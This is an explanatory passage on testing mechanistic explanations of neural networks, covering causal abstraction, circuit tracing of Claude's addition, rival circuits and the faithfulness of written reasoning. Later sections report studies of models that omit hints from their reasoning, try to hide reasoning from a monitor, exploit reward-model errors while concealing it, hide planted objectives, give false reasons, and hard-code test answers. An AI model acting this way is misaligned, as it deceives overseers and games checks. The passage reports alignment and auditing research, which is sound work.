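Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition also omits Bunge's condition about laws. They contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with explanations by law, such as the claim that a metal rod expands because all metals expand when heated. Bunge made the same complaint about the drying shirt, but he still required laws. The omission makes little difference for individual units, because the weights fix exactly how each unit responds to its inputs. It matters more for learned features, which may not follow any simple rule.

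Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate values also match the network's at each layer. In the metal case, the equations M = 3X and Y = 2M are behaviourally faithful, but only M = 2X and Y = 3M are also explanatorily faithful.

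People might be unable to understand any explanation of this kind, because a network could depend on concepts that nobody can learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the contrary view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They consider some version of it necessary for the whole field, but they present it as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true.

### Causal abstraction and three digits

A simple model is a *causal abstraction* of a network if interventions on the model's variables have the same effects as corresponding interventions on parts of the network. To test this, Geiger and colleagues assign each variable in the simple model to a set of neurons. They then use an *interchange intervention*, which replaces those neurons' activations in one run with their activations from another.

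A network that adds three digits a, b and c could first compute a + b and then add c, or first compute b + c and then add a. Both hypotheses give the correct sum for all 1,000 possible inputs, so they cannot be distinguished by studying only inputs and outputs.

Run the network on (1, 2, 3), for which the output is 6, and also on (4, 5, 7). Then repeat the run on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at the place that supposedly holds the intermediate sum with those from (4, 5, 7). If that place holds a + b, the new value is 9 and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds b + c, the new value is 12 and the output should be 1 + 12 = 13. Other results are possible too:

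| What the replaced activations hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |
| c alone | 10 |
| a + b | 12 |
| b + c | 13 |
| a + c | 13 |
| a + b + c | 16 |

An output of 13 would refute the hypothesis that this place holds a + b, but would not show whether it holds b + c or a + c. A researcher therefore needs more than one swap and must choose them carefully. Geiger and colleagues use a swap from (4, 5, 6), which is enough to illustrate the method but can't distinguish a + b from b + c, because both hypotheses predict 12. If the swapped values come from (a′, b′, c′), the a + b hypothesis predicts a′ + b′ + c and the b + c hypothesis predicts a + b′ + c′. These predictions are equal whenever a and c change by the same amount.

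A network might also fit neither hypothesis. For example, it might compute all three pairwise sums, a + b, b + c and a + c, and halve their total. For the input (1, 2, 3), the pairwise sums are 3, 5 and 4, and half their total is 6, the correct output. Changing the value of a + b from 3 to 9 makes the output 9, which neither hypothesis predicts.

This example has a million ordered pairs of inputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the simple model's prediction. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure how faithful a hypothesis is. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls an abstraction exact if the accuracy is 100% and approximate if it is lower. In practice, researchers aim only for approximate abstraction of large language models.

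A low score can arise by coincidence. If the place holds b + c, a test for a + b will still find a match in 6.7% of the million swaps. Coincidences are much more common in tasks with few possible answers. Geiger and colleagues reduced this problem in some of their results by counting only swaps that changed the output.

The researchers applied the method to networks that judge how two sentences are logically related. For instance, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm can solve the task by comparing matching phrases and then combining the results. The researchers looked for the results of these comparisons inside a network based on BERT, a language model from Google. This network answered 88% of the test questions correctly, and they found that it partly followed the algorithm. A simpler network answered only 46% correctly and showed no such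 structure.

The BERT result is less surprising given that the researchers had also trained the network on labelled pairs of phrases, which made it more likely to form the variables they later looked for. Without that extra training, the network's accuracy fell to about 55%.

If a variable is spread over several neurons, swapping whole neurons would change other variables too. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) deals with this by converting the activations to new coordinates, swapping one of those, and converting back. In the example of dogs and tax, suppose neurons A and B have activations of 3 and 1, so that dogs is 2 and tax is 1. In another run the activations are 4 and −2, so that dogs is 1 and tax is 3. To swap only dogs, the researcher combines dogs = 1 from the other run with tax = 1 from the original run, which means setting neuron A to 2 and neuron B to 0. Neither of these activations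 occurs in either run, even though the researcher has changed only dogs.

### How a language model added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied similar ideas to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company had released in 2024. They trained a more readable replacement for part of the model, with 30 million learned features instead of neurons, and traced which features affected which others for a given text. The replacement might not work the way the original does, so they treated each trace as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening on the original model.

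*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that correctly answered "Austin" when a sentence asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A trace of the model's computation showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model wrote "Sacramento". The trace also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so in the terms of mediation analysis, Dallas had both a direct effect and an indirect effect through Texas.

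For 36 + 59, the trace split into parallel paths. In the path for the last digits, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a "lookup" feature for that combination, which activated features for sums ending in 5. Other paths dealt with rough size and activated a feature for sums near 92. The model answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The lookup feature is more than a convenient summary, because the model cannot recognise a sum in one step. A feature in the replacement model is active when a weighted total of its inputs is high enough. If f(a, b) is that total for the digits a and b, measured from the threshold, then it consists of a part that depends on a and a part that depends on b. It follows that

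f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" has to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also be wrongly active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, as Ameisen and colleagues point out.

The researchers tested the trace by reversing the activations of chosen features in the original model. Reversing the features for rough size disturbed the estimate of the sum but not the path for the last digit. Reversing the features for a final 6 disturbed the last digit and left the path for rough size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. But reversing the features for a final 9 produced 91, whereas 6 + 6 would have given 92. These experiments are stronger evidence that the paths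 are separate than they are for any exact account of how the last digit changes.

A different experiment gave a cleaner result. The lookup feature for 6 + 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

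They also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the trace of the calculation showed the same parallel paths as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training texts and learned to do addition through a separate process.

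The trace is more credible because Nikankin and colleagues, who had studied individual neurons, also concluded that language models add by combining many rules of thumb. But Lindsey and colleagues report that the Anthropic method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the texts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The method also doesn't explain why the model moves information from one word to another, because it takes as given how the model does so.

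The replacement model is also less accurate over long chains of steps. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged in later layers. The strongest evidence therefore comes from experiments in which the original model's final answer changed as the trace predicted, as it did for Sacramento and 1998.

### Written reasoning as an intermediate variable

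The model's account of carrying the 1 came after its answer, so the account could not have affected the answer. But many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A program feeds each new token back into the network, so the written steps can influence what follows. Those steps are part of the input to a single run of the network, but in the whole program they are an intermediate variable that anybody can read and edit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify explanations based on written reasoning as system-level, which puts them outside mechanistic interpretability.

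Researchers can test whether the written steps affect the answer by changing them. If a model has written "6 + 9 = 15", they can replace the 15 with 14 and let the model continue. An answer of 94 would suggest that the model used the written number, whereas 95 would suggest that it either corrected the mistake or computed the sum another way. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests by cutting reasoning short or adding mistakes to it. Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

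In 2025, Paul Bogdan and colleagues measured how much individual sentences in a model's written reasoning affect its final answer. They had a model rewrite its reasoning many times from a given point, and compared the final answers when it did and did not produce a sentence with the same meaning as the original. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to matter more than sentences that carried out a calculation. This suggests that some written steps affect the answer, though a reader cannot assume that every step does.

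Written reasoning can also influence a model's answer while leaving out something else that influenced it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The hint could have influenced the answer without affecting the written reasoning, or it could have led the model to write arguments for the hinted answer that then helped to produce it. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by editing the arguments and checking whether the answer changes, but not by counting mentions of the hint.

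The steps may even depend on the answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a mathematical example in which Claude settled on the final number first and then found steps that led to it. Suppose a user asks for 5 times the cosine of some large angle and mentions having got 4. A model that cannot work out the cosine could work backwards from the user's 4 and write 0.8, because 5 × 0.8 is 4. The 0.8 would then look like a cause of the answer even though it was derived from it.

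A researcher also cannot use the front-door formula to calculate a question's whole effect from the written steps, because a language model can still use the original question and the activations it has already computed when it writes the answer. More of the effect is likely to pass through the written steps when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without them. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave models tasks of this kind and told them to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read their reasoning. The models struggled to do this without substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

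## Testing whether a proposed mechanism explains a neural network

Two research groups gave contradictory explanations of how the same small network solves a problem in algebra. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network multiplies matrices that stand for the items it combines. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues concluded that it checks which of certain subsets those items belong to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use the case to argue that researchers need better ways of choosing between explanations. Swapping activations can refute a hypothesis about a network, but rival hypotheses may pass the same test.

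### Rival circuits in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

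The researchers first searched for circuits by taking every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output and running it with the rest removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR without a mistake. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logical step. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. If we count activations above 0.25 as "yes", the unit computes "at least one input is 1", but with a threshold of 0.75 it computes "both inputs are 1". Although the interpretations of different units had to be consistent with one another, the circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

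Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places that could hold the intermediate steps. They used the same kind of swaps as Geiger and colleagues. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the network in which every swap had the predicted effect, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four functions. The researchers could not search all of a much larger network that distinguishes handwritten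 0s from 1s, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Running a circuit on its own shows that it is enough to compute XOR, but the whole network might not depend on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a network with two parallel pathways, A and B, either of which can reproduce the behaviour alone. The circuit with only A implies that disabling A would change the output, which is false because B would still produce it. Adding interventions on single components therefore restores a unique answer in this case. It would not necessarily remove all 159 perfect matches in the XOR network, because those had already passed tests by intervention.

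The problem seen in toy networks also occurs in language models, but its extent varies widely. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines language models from three families as they answer ordinary questions. It takes the group of neurons that a typical demonstration would report and tests every subset of it. Alternatives were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high.

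### Matching almost any network to any algorithm

The XOR experiments allowed only simple ways of matching activations to variables. Researchers often convert a layer's activations to new coordinates before matching them, as with the neurons that responded to both dogs and tax, and most use only linear conversions. Causal abstraction requires interventions on a simple model to match interventions on the network, but it does not require the conversion to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if any reversible conversion is allowed.

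They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then a perfect abstraction of any network that solves the task. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must keep enough information to identify the input and must have, for any given output, some activations that would lead to it. The network must also have enough room to match the algorithm's steps in the right order.

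The network that adds three digits shows roughly how this works. Suppose the activations in one layer are different for each of the 1,000 inputs. A researcher can then choose coordinates in which one part records a + b and another part records the whole input. Take the run on (1, 2, 3) and replace its a + b with the 9 from (4, 5, 7). No real input produces the combination of 9 and (1, 2, 3), so the researcher can choose which activations it converts back to. Choosing activations that make the network output 12 (9 + 3) confirms the hypothesis that it computes a + b first. The same method can also confirm the hypothesis that it computes b + c first, because the conversion carries out the hypothesized algorithm and the network only has to produce the answer.

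Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a computer could learn such conversions in practice. They gave language models from the Pythia family sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their proposed algorithm records whether the second sentence starts with the first name or the second, then picks the other. With a powerful enough conversion, the algorithm matched models of every size they tried, including two that never learned the task. It even matched every swap in models with random weights. A different algorithm matched more than 80% of swaps in a smaller network with random weights, which was meant to detect whether pairs of inputs were equal.

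A perfect score on swaps cannot by itself show that a network uses an algorithm, because an untrained network can also get a perfect score, even though it has no method for picking the right name.

### Three replies

One reply is to allow only linear conversions. In the Pythia experiment, linear conversions came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as it should in a good test. But this restriction assumes that networks represent concepts linearly, and there is evidence that they represent some concepts in other ways. The linear conversion also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so the conversion may have learned part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and say they know of no principled way to weigh a conversion's complexity against its accuracy.

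Another reply is to run the same test on an untrained network and see how much better the trained one does. This comparison matters for learned features as well as for algorithms. Researchers often score features by asking a language model to describe each one, then checking how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that features from networks with random weights often scored about as well as features from trained ones. A likely reason is that even a random network responds differently to different words, so a label like "the word 'river'" can be accurate even though the network has learned nothing about rivers.

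*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related comparison between fully trained *sparse autoencoders*, the usual kind of network for finding learned features, and versions that kept some of their random starting values. The fully trained versions reproduced the original activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at detecting a property of the text in 21 of 30, and at changing what the model does in 20 of 30. Each comparison used only three training runs, so some real differences may have gone undetected. Still, a researcher who reports only that learned features did well on one of these tasks leaves out how well partly random ones would have done.

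Testing on new inputs provides a further check. Sutter and colleagues trained a conversion on sentences with one set of names, and it mostly failed on sentences with other names, as we would expect if it had memorised its training examples.

The third reply accepts that there are several valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists can describe a planet's motion with either Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which use different quantities but give identical predictions. An explanation that is good enough for prediction and control may not need to be the only one.

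This seems right when the rival explanations make the same predictions about every possible intervention on the network, but circuits often don't. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst must make when looking for a circuit, and concluded that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the example inputs with others that mean the same thing can also produce a substantially different circuit. An engineer who planned to remove an unwanted behaviour by disabling a circuit would need to know which one to disable.

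### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

An earlier study in neuroscience suggested that complete information about a system's interior might not lead to understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common methods from brain research to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. A simulation of the chip starting up one of three video games gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

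They first disabled the transistors one at a time, much as a neurologist studies patients with damage to different parts of the brain. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and disabling any of another 1,565 had no effect. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not for others. These transistors do simple jobs such as adding binary digits, which one game happened to need while it was starting up and another did not, so it would be a mistake to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

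Some transistors switched on more often when the last dot on the screen had a particular brightness, although Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors had no direct role in setting it. They also used a statistical method to infer which regions of the chip affect which, and it found some real connections but missed others. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real and important, but knowing about them does not show that the chip carries out instructions.

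People sometimes read more into the study than it shows. The researchers watched the chip only as it started three games, and they suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been running simpler programs. A scientist who already suspected that the chip adds binary numbers could have fed it numbers and looked for the carry. The data were enough to test that idea, but none of the methods led to it. Researchers who study neural networks are in much the same position, but they have no engineers' diagram to check their answers against.

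### Finding hidden objectives

When it is hard to tell directly whether an explanation of a network is correct, researchers can test whether looking inside the network helps people do something useful. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in the programs that score its answers during training, and to conceal this. One supposed error was that the programs preferred recipes with chocolate. The researchers then asked four teams who did not know the model's objective to find it, and three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

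The three successful teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data, which included documents describing the scoring errors. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether studying the weights or reading the documents made the difference. To separate these effects, Anthropic would have needed one team with the weights but not the documents, and another with the documents but not the weights.

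Human teams are also scarce, and a team can't investigate the same model afresh a second time. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and training had made it unlikely to admit this. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

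With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It had a second AI model write the openings of many different texts, which the model under investigation then continued. Tools that used the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had been through the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. With the stricter kind, these tools made the agent's results slightly worse.

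In one case, learned features helped the agent, but less than the tool that continues texts. The agent was investigating a model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation, and it found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting. With learned features it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance prompted it to ask about AI policy. With the tool that continues texts, it succeeded in 15.

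That tool has an advantage similar to the one in Anthropic's earlier experiment. A model trained on documents that describe its behaviour may write similar documents when it continues a text, giving the investigator something close to the training data. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. The results also depend on the agent's skill. One model cheated at programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The learned features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked only general questions about code and missed the cheating.

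Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled how much a model reveals in conversation. They trained 720 copies of a small model from Google to answer yes or no according to a secret rule. For example, a copy might use up to four of ten facts about a car to decide whether to buy it. Some copies learned to give their true reasons, some to give false ones, and some to give none. An AI system saw ten of a copy's answers, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the copy's answers to 90 other questions. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

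| Extra information | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| What the model says when asked why | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Learned features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it gave its true reasons. Otherwise the best method was *relevance patching*, which refines a simpler method based on gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Computing one requires access to the weights, but the result describes only the input-output relation, not any intermediate variable. Learned features and circuit tracing, which do describe intermediate variables, gave no reliable benefit.

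Zhong and colleagues also tried an ordinary program that had no access to the network's interior but was designed to look for the right kind of rule. It predicted by taking a vote among rules that fitted the ten answers. It was right 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% of the time in the three conditions, about as often as the AI system with simple gradients. Knowing the form of the rule therefore helped about as much as having those gradients.

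There is a mathematical limit on what any tool can add. Let I be the information that its output carries about the model's next answer, beyond what the earlier answers and stated reasons already reveal. With I measured in natural units, the best achievable accuracy can rise by at most

√(I/2)

If I is 0.02, the rise is at most 10 percentage points. If I is zero, even a perfectly accurate description of the network's internals cannot improve the predictions.

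How much a model reveals in conversation matters in other experiments too. *How to train your model organism* (2026) had an AI agent look for biases that researchers had planted in models. The agent's success at finding them without examining the models' internals correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the models stated their bias. A planted objective that the model readily talks about is therefore a poor test of whether anyone needs to examine its internals.

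These experiments all used behaviours that researchers had added through brief extra training. An objective that developed over the whole of training might be harder to find from the model's behaviour, its internals, or both. The rules in *Pando* were also simple and concerned facts stated in the question, which suits methods that score inputs.

### Learned features and simpler methods

Researchers also use learned features to *steer* a model, which means changing its activations to alter what it writes. Simpler methods include asking for the change in the prompt and adding the average difference between the model's activations on two sets of texts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) cites work by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues that found learned features uncompetitive for steering. It also names two tasks for which learned features seemed to be the best method at the time: interpreting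 the models that predict people's preferences, and preventing unwanted behaviour in a model's output.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that learned features, which it treats as a collection of unlabelled probes, can outperform simple baselines at steering. It also warns that the best combination of activations for detecting something may not represent it cleanly. A smoke alarm detects fires, but setting one off does not start a fire. A feature that steers poorly may therefore still detect something, and good steering doesn't prove that a feature's label is correct.

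A method can also be useful without explaining anything. If adding some numbers to the activations makes a model more polite, an engineer can use them without knowing what they represent. Conversely, a mechanistic explanation may not be enough to control a model reliably. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds a clear gap between the two, partly because researchers may find one pathway behind a behaviour and miss the others.

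### Five questions about a claimed explanation

The failures described so far suggest five questions to ask about any claim to have explained a neural network:

1. What exactly does it explain? It might be a single word of output, a kind of behaviour, or the way one part responds to another.
2. What could somebody find inside the network that would show it to be wrong?
3. Does it correctly predict the results of new interventions, and the network's behaviour on new inputs?
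4. Which rival explanations have researchers tested, and how does an untrained network do on the same test?
5. Does it do better than a good description of the inputs and outputs alone?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on four accounts in the philosophy of science of how scientists should choose between theories. From these they collect *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Any explanation of this kind must be falsifiable, as the second question requires, and must describe a causal process. Among the other virtues, the most important for choosing between valid explanations are *simplicity*, *fruitfulness* (success with data that nobody had when the explanation was devised), and being *hard to vary*.

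An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve its score on

log(accuracy) − complexity

Here accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed results, and complexity can be the number of bits needed to state the explanation. Suppose someone adds an exception to account for an awkward result, which raises the accuracy from 1/8 to 1/2. The base-2 logarithm of the accuracy rises by 2 bits, but if the exception takes 10 bits to state, the score falls by 8, so the original explanation was better.

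This partly answers Sutter and colleagues. If we count the conversion of the activations as part of the explanation, a huge conversion that can match any algorithm adds many bits. But the number of bits depends on the language we use to describe the conversion, so the formula doesn't fully settle how to weigh complexity against accuracy.

*Co-explanation* is another of the virtues, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think current methods often neglect it. It measures how much better an explanation accounts for several results together than one at a time. Suppose two experiments each have an even chance of success, and their outcomes are independent under one theory but always match under another. The probability that both succeed is then 1/4 under the first theory and 1/2 under the second. If both do succeed, the second theory scores one bit higher on co-explanation because it connects the results.

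The virtues and the five questions overlap a good deal, but they serve different purposes. The virtues help someone choose between two explanations they already have. They are less useful for checking whether anyone looked for a second explanation, or whether an account without a mechanism would have done as well.

A good test case for these questions is Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a last digit with a rough estimate of the sum. Strictly, the claim explains only that one answer, although Anthropic clearly expects the same paths to handle other sums. It would have been wrong if suppressing the feature for "6 + 9" had left the last digit of the answer unchanged.

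Its best result is on the third question, because replacing that feature also changed the predicted year of a journal volume, as expected. One feature therefore accounts for results in two quite different texts, which is a good example of co-explanation. The test that reversed the features for a final 9 was less exact.

The fourth question is harder. The obvious rival is the school method given in the model's own description. The feature for sums near 92 counts against this, because the school method does not use a rough estimate. But changing the last digits to 9 + 9 does not separate the two accounts, since 9 + 9 also carries a 1 and both predict 98. A better test would replace "6 + 9" with "2 + 1", which carries nothing. The school method would then give 3 for the last digit and 3 + 5 = 8 for the tens, making 83. Under Anthropic's account, the estimate would stay at about 92, so the answer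 would be 93, the nearest number ending in 3.

Anyone who can add will predict the answer 95 without knowing anything about the network. The mechanism is more useful for predicting mistakes. If the estimate is too high, say 101 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 105, so the model should sometimes be wrong by exactly 10 in either direction. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85 but never 105. Researchers could look for such errors by giving the model thousands of sums, without examining its internals.
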